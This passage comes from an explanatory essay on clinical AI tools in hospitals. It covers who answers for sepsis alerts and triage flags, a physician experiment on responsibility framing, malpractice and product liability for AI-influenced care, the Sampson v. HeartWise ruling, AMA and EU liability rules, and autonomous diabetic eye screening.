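Such a separation can also work well. In *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care*, emergency nurses received the alerts and decided whether to involve a physician. They passed on about 55% of the alerts, and the patients concerned were more likely to get antibiotics on time. The study reports lower mortality after the hospital introduced the model. The nurses presumably passed on alerts for the patients who looked sickest, and physicians might have treated those patients promptly anyway. But the hospital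 had given the nurses a definite decision to make, and it said it chose them partly because they used the patients' charts throughout the day.

Practical details can determine who receives an alert. *Design and Implementation of a Real-time Monitoring Platform for Optimal Sepsis Care* describes an emergency department in which several clinicians were responsible for each patient. The designers decided to page both the resident or advanced practitioner, who would place the orders and talk to the bedside nurse, and the senior physician, who would supervise. When two people are paged, each can assume that the other is dealing with the alert, but here each had a different job. The designers also wanted to alert the bedside nurses, who play a large part in sepsis care, but the nurses didn't carry pagers.

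### A flag that became an order

An alert can also gain authority as it passes from person to person. Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* (2026) describes an elderly woman who arrived by ambulance at St. Rose Dominican Hospital in Nevada with dangerously low blood pressure. The hospital's system flagged her for possible sepsis, and the charge nurse, following protocol, told another nurse, Adam Hart, to start intravenous fluids. Hart saw that the woman had a dialysis catheter, which meant her kidneys were failing and the extra fluid could end up in her lungs. The charge nurse told him to go ahead because of the alert, and he refused. A physician who overheard the argument ordered dopamine instead, which raises blood pressure without adding fluid.

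It is hard to say who decided to give this woman fluids. The software only estimated a risk, the people who wrote the protocol had never met her, and the charge nurse was passing on what the protocol required. Only Hart had examined her, and he could refuse the treatment but not order a different one.

The story comes from Hart, and the hospital said it could not comment on a specific case. It is also unclear how much the AI contributed. Even without a flag, staff might have started fluids for a patient with dangerously low blood pressure. A rigid protocol can also cause the same argument when a human raises the alarm. But the flag gave the charge nurse a reason to insist after Hart objected.

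### Tools that clinicians must use but did not choose

Hospitals often require staff to respond to a tool they had no part in choosing. Elven Mitchell is an intensive care nurse at a Kaiser Permanente hospital in California, where a central team monitors patients remotely and sends alerts to the wards. He told Scientific American that he estimates about half of the alerts are false, but hospital policy requires the bedside staff to evaluate every one. He said this takes nurses away from patients they already know to be at high risk. Kaiser Permanente replied that it tests and monitors its tools rigorously, and that they support clinicians, who still make the decisions.

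If half of the alerts are real, the system is doing fairly well, since one that never gave a false alarm would probably miss many patients. Mitchell's complaint is about the policy. If a ward gets 12 alerts in a shift and each takes ten minutes to evaluate, the policy has created two hours of work. Unless the hospital adds staff, that time is taken from other patients. If one of them deteriorates unnoticed, people will ask what the nurse was doing but probably won't ask who wrote the policy.

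At UC Davis Health, nurses tried to settle such questions beforehand. In 2023 the hospital introduced BioButton, a sensor on the patient's chest that continuously tracks heart rate, temperature and breathing. Melissa Beebe, a nurse and union representative, used a clause in the union's contract to request a meeting with the hospital's leaders before the rollout. Among other things, the nurses wanted to know how quickly they would have to respond to an alert. Beebe says the leaders had few clear answers. The hospital stopped using the device after about a year, saying the alerts had no clear advantage over existing monitoring.

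The expected response time determines who is at fault when a nurse gets to an alert after 40 minutes. The courts must decide separately whether a duty to use the tool changes a clinician's legal position.

Staff who will have to respond to a tool are often absent when the hospital chooses or builds it. Nigam Shah, chief data scientist at Stanford Health Care, told Scientific American that this "happens all the time". He staffed his own data science team with doctors but no nurses until the chief nursing officer objected.

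### Findings and delays without an owner

Some outputs are nobody's responsibility because nobody asked for them. Suppose the invented hospital adds software that checks every chest X-ray for lung nodules, small spots that are usually harmless but occasionally early cancer. An emergency doctor orders a chest X-ray to check a woman for a broken rib, and the software marks a possible nodule. By the time the result arrives, the woman has gone home. The radiologist mentions the nodule in the report and assumes the emergency doctor will read it. The woman's family doctor doesn't know she had an X-ray.

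Radiologists have always come across things they weren't looking for, but software can greatly increase how many need follow-up. If it marks a possible nodule on 3% of a hospital's 10,000 X-rays a year, that makes 300 to follow up. If each takes 20 minutes to compare with older films, discuss with the patient and book a repeat scan, the hospital has 100 more hours of work a year. The hospital could easily approve the purchase because the software finds more nodules, without deciding who will do that work.

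A reordered queue can also have consequences that nobody chose. When the chest X-ray tool moves a flagged scan to the front, everyone it overtakes waits longer. This is harmless for most of them, but one may be the man whose pneumothorax the software missed. At the accuracy Qure.ai reported, the tool flags about 1 scan in 18 for pneumothorax, so in a morning queue of 40, about two scans would move ahead of his. At five minutes a scan, he would wait up to ten minutes longer. A tool that flagged a third of the scans could delay him by more than an hour.

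Nobody would have decided that the patient should wait. The radiologist read the next scan on the list, as usual, and the software's maker never promised to catch every case. The hospital approved the new reading order because it helps patients on average, and it may be right to do so. But it will notice the delays only if somebody checks how long the patients the software missed had to wait.

### What clinicians believe they answer for

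Most clinicians seem to think that they are responsible, whatever the tool contributed. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026) reviewed 140 studies published between January 2015 and October 2025. They found 27 that discussed accountability, and in 13 papers the clinician was held to remain responsible. Only two described how influence over decisions had spread to vendors, developers, implementers and the people who design workflows. Strong and colleagues call this a "responsibility-control mismatch". They add that studies often discuss accountability but rarely test it, so these counts reflect what researchers and their participants think and can't establish that the mismatch harms patients.

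*Evaluating accountability, transparency, and bias in AI-assisted healthcare decision-making* (Nouis, Uren and Jariwala, 2025) reports interviews with 40 clinicians, administrators and developers in one English hospital trust. Of the 40, 28 thought that clinicians should bear the main responsibility for patients' outcomes, and 23 thought that developers or the institution should share it, so at least 11 must have held both views. The two views can be consistent, since a doctor can be the first to answer to the patient while the developer answers to the hospital for a faulty product. But the participants had no agreed way to divide responsibility. One developer asked whether the user or the algorithm is at fault when a system gives a patient the wrong priority, and said they needed a protocol for reporting such incidents.

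One administrator in the same trust said they log every AI recommendation and whether staff followed it. Other staff worried that these logs aren't used in the trust's investigations of serious incidents. If so, the trust could investigate an injury without finding out what the software had recommended.

*Healthcare Professionals' Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan* (Abu Assab, Al Bahar and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 22 health professionals. A psychiatrist expected to be held liable, as the clinician of record, for following wrong AI advice, but didn't know whether the hospital or the software company would be liable too. A cardiologist expected to answer for the result whether he had overridden good advice or the AI had been wrong.

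A senior oncology nurse in the same study said she would trust a tool if the hospital had declared it verified and safe, because she couldn't evaluate an algorithm herself. This is sensible, but the hospital may be relying on its clinicians to notice when the tool is wrong, in which case each has reason to believe the other is checking. Many of the Jordanian participants had not used AI routinely and were describing how they expected it to work, so their answers reflect their fears more than their experience.

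*Barriers and facilitators to optimal sepsis care*, a review of staff views, found that nurses and acute care physicians saw machine learning alerts as a support and placed the final responsibility on the clinician. In Finland, Yousefi Dahka and Koivumäki (2026) interviewed four doctors and five AI experts for *Bridging perspectives*. Both groups said that responsibility and redefining roles were important to introducing AI successfully.

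### The Liu and Wu experiment

If shared responsibility makes clinicians less careful, telling them how responsible they are should change how well they diagnose. Liu and Wu (2026) tested this in *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis* with licensed physicians on a Chinese online research platform. They randomly assigned 105 physicians to four groups and excluded nine who failed attention checks, leaving 24 in each group.

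One group read that physicians bore full responsibility for the diagnosis, and another read that physicians and the AI's developers shared it equally. A third, the "dynamic" group, got reminders of their responsibility when they disagreed with the AI. The control group got none of these interventions.

Each physician diagnosed ten written cases, five easy and five difficult, adapted from China's medical licensing examination. For each case, physicians gave a first diagnosis and rated their confidence in it from 1 to 7, then saw a diagnosis and rationale from GPT-5.2. They moved on to the next case if the two diagnoses matched; otherwise, they could revise their answer and rate their confidence again.

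| Group | Final accuracy | Difference from control, in percentage points (95% CI) | Gap between confidence and accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 59.2% | | 0.150 |
| Full responsibility | 59.6% | +0.4 (−8.9 to 9.8) | 0.193 |
| Equal responsibility | 49.6% | −9.6 (−19.9 to 0.7) | 0.383 |
| Dynamic responsibility | 71.7% | +12.5 (4.3 to 20.7) | 0.040 |

The last column shows *calibration*, or how well the physicians' confidence matched their results. Liu and Wu converted confidence to a scale from 0 to 1 and measured its distance from accuracy, so a physician who was 80% confident and right 60% of the time would have a gap of 0.20. A smaller gap means better calibration. The gap was significantly larger in the equal group than in the control group and significantly smaller in the dynamic group. If the equal group's gap was all overconfidence, which seems likely, its members were nearly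 90% confident on average and right about half the time.

Telling physicians that they were fully responsible made no detectable difference. This fits the interviews, since physicians who already assume they will be held responsible for the result learn little from reading it on a screen. But the confidence interval includes both a gain and a loss of almost nine points.

The result for equal responsibility is what diffusion would predict, but the evidence for lower accuracy is weak. The difference was not statistically significant against the control group (P = .07) and was barely significant against the full-responsibility group (P = .047), which was one of six comparisons between groups on accuracy alone. Liu and Wu did not measure how responsible anyone felt, and they describe diffusion only as a plausible explanation. Physicians may instead have taken the developers' half of the responsibility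 as a sign that the advice was reliable.

The improvement in the dynamic group is statistically stronger (P = .004), but its cause is unclear. Physicians in the equal and dynamic groups started out about as accurate as the others, and both groups changed their diagnoses more often than the control group. The two groups did not differ significantly in how often they changed diagnoses, yet one finished 22 points ahead of the other. They must have differed in which diagnoses they changed or what they changed them to. Liu and Wu don't report how often GPT-5.2 was right, so it's hard to tell whether the reminders helped physicians accept good advice or resist bad advice.

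The calibration figure for the dynamic group is also surprisingly good. With only ten cases each, even physicians who judged their own chances perfectly would typically show a gap of around 0.10 by luck. An average of 0.04 might mean that overconfidence and underconfidence cancelled out in the calculation.

The physicians knew what they had been told about responsibility. The result comes from online vignettes and may not hold on a ward. Liu and Wu recorded their plan on a public site before collecting data but registered the study as a trial only afterwards. The journal's editor judged the risk of bias to be low but still advised readers to assess the claims carefully.

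The reminders may have worked only because they made physicians pause at the right moment. A fifth group that saw "please check this case again" at each disagreement, with no mention of responsibility, would have tested that. Either kind of prompt might also stop working after a few hundred cases, and Liu and Wu suggest that alert fatigue could weaken the effect over time.

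## Who is liable when AI-influenced care harms a patient

Liu and Wu could tell the physicians in their study who was responsible for a diagnosis. After a real injury, a court decides who is responsible, often years later and under rules that mostly predate AI. Under those rules, liability depends on what each party did and promised, and only indirectly on how much the tool influenced the decision. A clinician can therefore be liable for an error they had little chance of catching.

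The man whose pneumothorax went unflagged could sue the doctor who discharged him, the hospital and the software's maker. Each claim has its own legal test, and the details vary by country and by US state.

### Negligence and the standard of care

To win a negligence claim, a patient must prove that the clinician owed them a duty and breached it, and that the breach injured them. Duty is rarely in dispute between a doctor and a patient. Courts judge breach against the *standard of care*, which is what a reasonably competent clinician would do in the circumstances. They usually rely on experts from the same specialty to explain that standard.

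The standard applies to the doctor's conduct, not the result. If the night doctor had opened the film and missed a pneumothorax too faint for most emergency doctors to see, he probably would not have been negligent. But he never opened it, and the software's label says it is not for ruling out a pneumothorax. The whole department had the same habit, but that won't help him much because a court can find a common practice careless.

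The man must also show that the discharge probably caused his injury. Suppose treatment that night would have prevented the collapse in 40% of patients like him. He loses under the usual rule, even if the discharge was careless, because he would more likely than not have collapsed anyway. Some US states, however, compensate patients for a lost chance of a better outcome.

### Claims against the maker and the hospital

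Product liability makes a company pay for injuries caused by a defective product. US law recognises defects in manufacture, design and warnings, and for some of them the patient doesn't have to prove that the company was careless. American courts have disagreed about whether software is a product. Even if it is one, a tool that missed 11 of 201 pneumothoraces, as its maker reported, is not obviously defective because it misses another. The man's lawyers would probably have to show that a safer design or a better warning was feasible, which takes expert witnesses and access to the company's records.

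Under the *learned intermediary* doctrine, makers of prescription drugs and many medical devices normally fulfil their duty to warn by warning the doctor, who is supposed to use that information in treating the patient. This makes sense when the doctor can act on the warning. It is less convincing when the warning is in a manual that only the purchasing committee received, or when it describes a weakness that the doctor can't recognise in a particular case. The doctrine concerns only warnings, so it doesn't by itself excuse a defective design.

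FDA review can give makers a further defence. Federal law blocks many state-law claims over devices that have passed premarket approval, the agency's strictest review. It usually doesn't block claims over devices cleared through a less strict review, as most AI tools have been.

A hospital is generally liable for its employees' negligence, but many American emergency doctors are contractors, which complicates the claim. A hospital can also be negligent itself, such as in how it chooses equipment or staffs a department. The invented hospital showed emergency doctors flags without explaining them and had nobody on site to read films at night. The man may have a better case against the hospital than against anyone else.

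Contracts can then shift the cost. A software company may ask its customers for an indemnification clause, which is a promise to cover the company's losses. KevinMD's *Clinical AI liability lands on you not the vendor* (2026), an opinion article, criticises vendor terms that put all the risk of a model's mistakes on the clinician's licence. NSO's *Liability and Risk Management for Using AI Tools*, a set of slides from an organisation that arranges malpractice insurance for nurses, advises buyers to negotiate for indemnification by the developer, adequate insurance to back it, and an agreement that the disclaimers in the terms of use won't apply. A hospital may have enough bargaining power to get these terms, unlike a doctor who clicks "accept" on a subscription.

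### Four combinations of advice and response

The woman who came in short of breath, with a clot in her lung, shows how liability depends on both the AI's advice and the doctor's response:

| Advice and response | What happens | What a court would ask |
|---|---|---|
| AI wrong, doctor follows | The assistant suggests pneumonia, and the doctor misses the clot | Would a competent doctor have considered a clot? |
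| AI wrong, doctor overrides | The assistant suggests pneumonia, but the doctor orders a scan and finds the clot | Usually nothing, because the AI's error injured nobody |
| AI right, doctor follows | The assistant suggests a clot, and the doctor confirms and treats it | If the treatment causes bleeding, was it reasonable to give it? |
| AI right, doctor overrides | The assistant suggests a clot, but the doctor treats her for pneumonia | Was it reasonable to dismiss the suggestion? |

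None of these questions is directly about whether the AI was right. *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence* (Price, Gerke and Cohen, 2019) makes this point using similar scenarios for American doctors. Suppose the software correctly recommends an unusually high dose of a drug for one patient. A doctor who gives the standard dose instead may harm the patient but has still met the standard of care. A doctor who follows a wrong recommendation for an unusual dose has departed from that standard and may be liable if the patient is injured. The law therefore encourages doctors to accept AI advice that matches their usual practice and to be wary of advice that differs from it, even though that advice may be the most useful.

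The standard of care can change, however, and Medical Economics' *The new malpractice frontier* (2025) says it may come to include AI. If most emergency departments used reliable software to look for clots, a doctor who ignored it or a hospital that never bought it could be negligent. No law specifies when this happens. It will depend on what expert witnesses tell courts about ordinary practice, and they will probably disagree for some years.

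A jury will also see different records in the two harmful combinations. When a doctor follows wrong advice, the record shows a decision that matches the tool's advice, but when he overrides correct advice, it shows a timestamped warning that he dismissed.

### How mock jurors judge radiologists

Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues tested how much this matters in *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (2025). They recruited 1,334 American adults online. Each read about a radiologist accused of missing either a brain bleed or lung cancer, and then judged whether the radiologist had met the duty of care. The researchers randomly varied whether the radiologist had used AI and whether the AI had found the abnormality. The share of participants who sided with the patient was roughly:

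| What participants read about AI | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| The radiologist used no AI | 56% | 65% |
| The AI also missed the abnormality | 50% | 64% |
| The AI found the abnormality | 73% | 79% |

Participants judged the radiologist much more harshly when the AI had found the abnormality that the radiologist missed. When the AI had missed it too, they judged the radiologist only slightly less harshly than when no AI was used, and the difference was not statistically significant. Participants who were told how often the AI was wrong tended to be more lenient, most clearly in the brain bleed case. A defence lawyer would therefore want the jury to hear how many false alarms the tool gives.

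In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer gave 2,000 American adults a scenario in which a doctor accepted or rejected an AI's treatment recommendation and the patient was harmed. When the AI recommended standard care, participants judged the doctor more favourably for accepting the advice than for rejecting it. When it recommended unusual care, they did not judge the doctor more favourably for rejecting it. Jurors may therefore be more tolerant of a doctor who follows unusual AI advice than the legal scenarios suggest.

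Both experiments asked people to react individually to a short written story. Real jurors hear opposing experts, receive instructions from a judge and argue with each other, and most malpractice claims never reach a jury. The results are still relevant because lawyers decide which cases to take and what to settle for partly by guessing how a jury would react.

### The Alabama heart-screening case

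Courts have decided few cases about software that influences diagnosis. The Alabama Supreme Court's *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation, et al* (2023) is among the most useful, although the software involved seems much simpler than modern AI.

Joshua Sampson was 29 when he went for heart screening in August 2015. His father had died the previous December from a congenital heart defect, and the family wanted to know whether they had inherited it. They chose a clinic in Albertville that two family doctors owned through their company, Isaac Health. The clinic used a screening programme licensed from HeartWise, a Texas company.

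The clinic's staff ran up to 31 tests on each patient and sent the measurements to HeartWise. HeartWise's employees entered them into its software, which labelled each result normal or abnormal according to set protocols and produced a report. No doctor at HeartWise reviewed the reports. Sampson's report listed his heart ultrasound measurements as within the normal range. One of the clinic's owners, Dr Saylor, read Sampson's heart tracing himself and judged it normal. He later testified that he did not believe the ultrasound images had gone to HeartWise, and that nobody interpreted them before Sampson died.

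In September, a nurse practitioner went through the report with Sampson and his mother. According to his mother, the nurse practitioner told him to lose weight, exercise and quit tobacco, but essentially gave him a clean bill of health. He collapsed and died on 5 October. A private autopsy attributed his death to hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, an inherited thickening of the heart muscle that can cause fatal heart rhythms.

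His widow, Alicia Sampson, sued HeartWise, the clinic and its two doctors for negligence, and HeartWise and the clinic for fraud. The trial court threw out the whole case before trial. She appealed, and the Supreme Court revived part of it:

- *Negligence by the clinic and its doctors.* The court revived these claims because the defendants had never asked the trial court to dismiss them.
- *Fraud by HeartWise.* The court revived this claim too. The family had looked at HeartWise's website before booking, and a fair-minded person could conclude that it helped to persuade Sampson to go.
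- *Fraud by the clinic.* This claim failed because Sampson was already at the clinic when he saw the sign and brochures there, and no evidence showed that he would have left without them.
- *Negligence by HeartWise.* This claim also failed, and the reasons are the part most relevant to AI.

The licence said the clinic "retains final decision-making authority with respect to patient care". HeartWise's job was to enter the measurements correctly, run accurate protocols and return the report. Alicia Sampson had accused the company of misreading the tests and failing to diagnose her husband, but the court held that reading the tests and making the diagnosis were the doctors' job.

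Besides relying on the contract, the court accepted that a serious mistake in a report could foreseeably injure a patient, and it identified wrong data and inaccurate protocols as mistakes that would have been HeartWise's responsibility. Alicia Sampson had alleged neither. Her complaint also didn't claim that HeartWise had designed the programme negligently, and her own experts didn't say so. One of them, a cardiologist, said that the programme suited people in their fifties, that the clinic should never have put a 29-year-old through it, and that he was not criticising HeartWise.

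*Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026), an Axios article, says the developer wasn't liable because its licence left final medical decisions to doctors. The article omits the developer's other reasons for winning on negligence, and it doesn't mention that the developer still faced a fraud claim. The court did not find anyone liable and sent the remaining claims back to the trial court. Two judges would have upheld the dismissal of the negligence claims against the clinic and doctors because Alicia Sampson had not asked the trial court to correct its mistake before appealing. Another dissented on fraud, partly because the patient had written on his intake form that he heard about the clinic from his sister.

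The case suggests that a patient who complains of a missed diagnosis may have no negligence claim against the software's maker if the maker's contract gives medical decisions to clinicians and the software works as promised. The maker still takes a risk if its advertising promises more than the contract. HeartWise's lawyers described its software as a tool for doctors, like an X-ray, while its brochure said that the assessment "eliminates months of experimentation finding the right diagnosis".

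The case also involved two of the mismatches in the invented hospital. The clinic used the programme on a patient outside the group it suited, and a normal result on a limited test was taken as reassurance about his whole heart. Both doctors could still face a claim, but unlike the night doctor, who partly lacked control, they owned the clinic and could have arranged for someone to look at the images.

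### The liability sink argument

Lawton and colleagues think AI decision support could regularly leave clinicians with blame that belongs elsewhere. They argue that in the usual form of decision support, the clinician is legally accountable for acting on a recommendation without enough understanding of, or practical control over, how the system reached it. They call such a clinician a *liability sink* because the clinician draws liability away from the system as a heat sink draws heat away from a machine.

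A harmed patient knows the doctor's name but may not know that software was involved. A claim against the doctor follows a familiar legal path, while a claim against the software company may require proof about a model that outsiders can't inspect. The company can also respond that the doctor had the final decision, which is probably written into its contract.

Lawton and colleagues also discuss harms that compensation payments would not reflect. Clinicians involved in a patient's injury often suffer lasting distress, which may be worse if they feel responsible for an error they could not have seen. Patients may also be worse off, because a doctor who spends the appointment checking the AI tool has less attention for what the patient wants.

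Clinicians rarely pay the full cost of a negligence claim themselves. In England, NHS bodies cover claims against their employees, and American doctors usually have insurance. But a claim can raise a doctor's premiums or lead to disciplinary proceedings, and US insurers must report malpractice payments made on a doctor's behalf to a national database that hospitals check before hiring.

The argument describes what the rules allow better than it describes what courts have done. Too few cases have been decided for anyone to know how often clinicians bear the liability for AI errors. The argument applies well to a doctor who receives an unexplained prediction, but mostly not to one who could have opened the patient's medication list in ten seconds.

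### The case for keeping clinicians liable

Defenders of the present rules plausibly argue that liability keeps clinicians careful. A doctor who could never be at fault for following software would have less reason to question it, and deferring to it could cause more harm. But the one experiment to test this, Liu and Wu's, found no detectable difference when physicians read that they were fully responsible. Liability can also encourage only the care that a person is able to take, and it doesn't give more time to a doctor who has 36 seconds per message.

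A better argument for holding the doctor liable is that injured patients need someone they can identify and sue. If the doctor isn't liable, the patient may face a vendor, the supplier of its underlying model and a hospital IT department, each blaming the others. A start-up may also have no money or no longer exist by the time of the trial. But the defendant doesn't necessarily have to be the doctor, because a hospital that was liable for everything its staff and software did would be just as easy to find and better able to pay.

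Care also depends on professional judgement, because software may have no record that a patient is frightened of injections or looks much sicker than her results suggest. Medicine gives clinicians authority over treatment partly because they answer for using it well, so doctors would find it hard to claim the final say over care while disclaiming all responsibility for their decisions. In August 2026, the American Medical Association (AMA), the largest American doctors' organisation, and the Digital Medicine Society published a framework on doctors' duties. According to TechTarget's *AMA, DiMe launch AI framework for physicians amid rapid tech progress*, it says that physicians are still ultimately responsible for decisions that reflect a patient's goals and circumstances.

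I don't give this last argument the most weight because it applies only to some faults. A doctor's duty to use judgement can justify liability for what the doctor can judge, but not for a fault in the training data.

### How liability changes care

Fear of liability can make clinicians agree with software against their own judgement. The juror results give a radiologist a reason to do so, since dismissing an alert that proves right looks very bad in court, while ordering an unnecessary scan rarely leads to a claim. At the accuracy Qure.ai reported, the chest X-ray tool would flag about 546 of the invented hospital's 10,000 films a year for pneumothorax, and about 357 of those flags would be false. A radiologist who ordered a CT scan for every flag, to be safe, would expose up to 357 patients to extra radiation and delay for no benefit. That radiologist would also have stopped correcting the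 tool's false alarms, which is half of a reviewer's job.

Other clinicians may avoid the tools. The AMA told the White House that concerns about liability make physicians hesitate to adopt AI. Its former president Jesse Ehrenfeld told TechNation that placing all liability on the end user would kill the market, and that many companies and trade associations agreed. In its annual survey, clear liability rules ranked highest among the regulatory actions physicians wanted before they would trust and use AI more (AMA, 2026).

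Despite this uncertainty, the share of physicians in the same survey who use AI professionally rose from 38% in 2023 to 81% in 2026. They most often use it to summarise research and write notes, so concern about liability may still be keeping some away from tools that diagnose or recommend treatment. A doctor who doesn't use such a tool avoids the timestamped warning it might produce, but avoiding that warning would be a bad reason to go without a useful second opinion.

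Liability also affects whether the makers of AI tools fix them. Suppose a company could spend $400,000 on retraining a model and so prevent injuries that would cost $1 million. If it expects to bear 30% of that cost, retraining saves it only $300,000, so it has no financial reason to do it. The doctors and hospitals who bear the other 70% would benefit from the retraining but can't do it themselves. Making the company bear the whole cost would give it a reason to retrain the model, but a hospital that pays nothing for misuse has less reason to train its staff. Efficient rules would make each party pay for the errors it can prevent more cheaply than the others can, although a court has to work out which errors those are after the injury.

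Becker's Hospital Review's *AI liability* argues that courts can't determine what caused an injury unless someone can reconstruct which version of the model ran, what it produced and how uncertain it was. Without records of these details, the patient may be able to prove only what the doctor did.

### What American doctors want

The AMA released a liability framework in October 2026. *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that the framework gives distinct responsibilities to physicians, developers and the organisations that deploy AI. The AMA argues that doctors shouldn't be expected to protect patients from harm by clinical AI when they don't control much of the tool's development and deployment. *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026) adds that the framework targets vendors' indemnification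 clauses. Earlier that month, the AMA had published a separate governance framework for AI that performs clinical functions. *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework* (Kallur) says this framework assigns accountability according to each party's authority, control, knowledge of the risks and ability to prevent harm. Neither framework is binding, but these four tests come close to directly answering the liability sink problem.

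On 9 November, the AMA's policymaking body went further and decided to lobby for new laws. Bettelheim reports that the laws would protect physicians who used an AI product as intended if it injures a patient. Organisations that require staff to use a particular product would be responsible for any resulting harmful errors. AI companies would have to carry adequate liability insurance and disclose their products' limits and performance. According to NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice*, the AMA also wants to protect physicians who choose not to use a tool or decline its recommendation.

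The AMA represents doctors, who would pay less under these proposals, but that doesn't make the proposals wrong. The compulsory-tool rule seems particularly fair, because whoever removes a clinician's choice should bear some of the consequences. The intended-use condition is also sensible, and it wouldn't protect the night doctor, who used a triage tool to rule out disease.

Broad protection for doctors who decline AI advice is harder to justify. Suppose the assistant correctly suggests a clot, the doctor ignores it for no good reason, and the woman dies. The product worked, so her family has no claim against the vendor. If the new law also protected the doctor, they might have no claim against anyone. Under a narrower rule, rejecting AI advice would not in itself be evidence of negligence, but the doctor would still be answerable for examining and treating her competently. That could remove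 some of the pressure on doctors to agree with the AI just to protect themselves legally, and the family could still bring a claim if her care was negligent.

Hospitals and device makers also favour rules that suit them, as the dispute over who should monitor these tools showed. The AMA had already argued, in an earlier policy reported by MedTech Dive, that developers are best placed to manage liability for system failures.

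The white paper *Avoiding the AI 'Off-Switch'* (2025) makes a related case. Its researchers included Lawton, and its funding came from the research foundation of Britain's Medical Protection Society, which defends doctors against claims. The paper recommends that AI tools give clinicians information rather than recommendations until product liability law changes. This would leave more of the decision to the doctor, though the experiments on anchoring suggest that information can steer a decision too.

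### The European Union's rules

The EU's new product liability directive, 2024/2853, applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person has to prove a defect, an injury and a causal link, but not that the maker was careless. *Who is accountable when clinical AI gets it wrong?* (2026), a blog post from the technology consultancy Cognizant, notes that medical technology companies that build AI into their products count as manufacturers under the directive.

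Several provisions deal with problems that make American claims difficult. A court can order the company to disclose evidence. It can also presume that a product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, if the patient shows that this is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. A company can't use a contract to exclude its liability to an injured person. Its liability to the patient also isn't reduced because someone else contributed to the harm, so a maker whose defective software misled a doctor can't avoid paying the patient by arguing that the doctor should have noticed.

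Even under the directive, the man with the pneumothorax would have to show that the software was defective, and a miss within its published error rate may not prove that. The directive covers products, not medical services, so national negligence law continues to govern doctors and hospitals. The European Commission proposed a separate directive on fault-based liability for AI but announced in 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal.

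Patients also depend on their governments to write the directive into national law, which EU countries must do by 9 December 2026. If a country is late, a patient there generally can't enforce the directive directly against a private company. Older software remains under the old rules, so for several years two patients injured by similar tools could have different rights. Becker's Hospital Review cites a World Health Organization survey from November 2025 in which only four countries in the organisation's European region reported having liability standards for AI errors. The survey also found that legal uncertainty was the leading barrier to adoption across the region.

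The EU's AI Act requires conditions in which a person can catch errors. Makers of high-risk systems must design them so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay alert to automation bias and override the output. Article 26, which Cognizant summarises, requires hospitals that use such systems to follow the maker's instructions, monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These duties don't expressly include giving reviewers enough time, which they often lack. But a hospital that assigned oversight of such a system to someone with no power to change the outcome would be breaking the law, and a patient's lawyer could use that.

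These duties will take effect later than the liability rules. The EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). For well over a year, a European patient may be able to sue the maker of a new diagnostic tool under the modernised liability rules while the hospital using it has no duty under Article 26 to give its reviewers the authority to overrule the tool.

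## AI that acts without a clinician deciding each case

The EU's oversight duties are based on the assumption that a hospital can name someone to overrule the tool. With an autonomous system, no clinician decides the individual case, which changes the mismatch between role and responsibility. The chest X-ray tool in the invented hospital gained its authority through habit, but an autonomous system usually gets it openly, from a regulator or a contract.

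A doctor who decides a case also owes the patient a duty of care, usually has malpractice insurance, often learns how the patient did, and can change the treatment. If software takes over the decision, someone has to arrange each of these separately.

### Screening for diabetic eye disease

Diabetes can damage the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, long before a person notices any loss of sight. In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR to screen for this damage in ordinary clinics without a specialist reading the images. The American company Digital Diagnostics now sells it as LumineticsCore.

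Clinic staff photograph both eyes, and the software checks whether the pictures are good enough. It then determines whether the patient has more than mild diabetic retinopathy. If so, the output is an instruction to refer the patient to an eye specialist. If not, it is an instruction to test again in 12 months. The authorisation covers adults aged 22 and over with diabetes who have not already been diagnosed with diabetic retinopathy.

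The company tested the system on 900 people at 10 primary care sites and compared its results with those of an independent reading centre. Among the 819 people with usable results, it found 173 of the 198 who had more than mild disease and cleared 556 of the 621 who did not. In a clinic where 100 of 1,000 patients have more than mild disease, it would therefore miss about 13 of them and send about 95 of the others to a specialist.

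Digital Diagnostics says it carries malpractice insurance and accepts liability for the system's diagnoses when clinics use it as labelled. Its founder, the ophthalmologist Michael Abràmoff, has argued that every maker of autonomous AI should do the same. This largely matches liability with authority, since the family doctor can't read a retinal photograph well enough to check the result. But a patient whose disease the system missed would still have to prove a legal claim. The clinic remains responsible for choosing the right patients and acting on the result.

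Follow-up after the AI exam is the weaker step. ACCESS, a randomised trial of 164 people aged 8 to 21 with diabetes, offered half of them the AI exam during a clinic visit and referred the rest to an eye specialist. Everyone in the AI group completed an eye exam, compared with 22% of the others, but only 64% of those with an abnormal AI result went on to see a specialist. The participants were also younger than the adults the FDA's authorisation covers, so the trial tested a use outside the stated task, though openly and with researchers monitoring it.

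### Prescription renewals in Utah

In January 2026 Utah launched a trial in which AI renews prescriptions, so it provides treatment rather than a referral. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can temporarily waive rules for companies that want to test AI. It made an agreement with Doctronic, which runs a health chatbot and sells video visits with doctors. *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that state and federal laws technically don't allow AI to handle prescriptions, but that Utah waived its requirements and the FDA signalled it doesn't plan to intervene.

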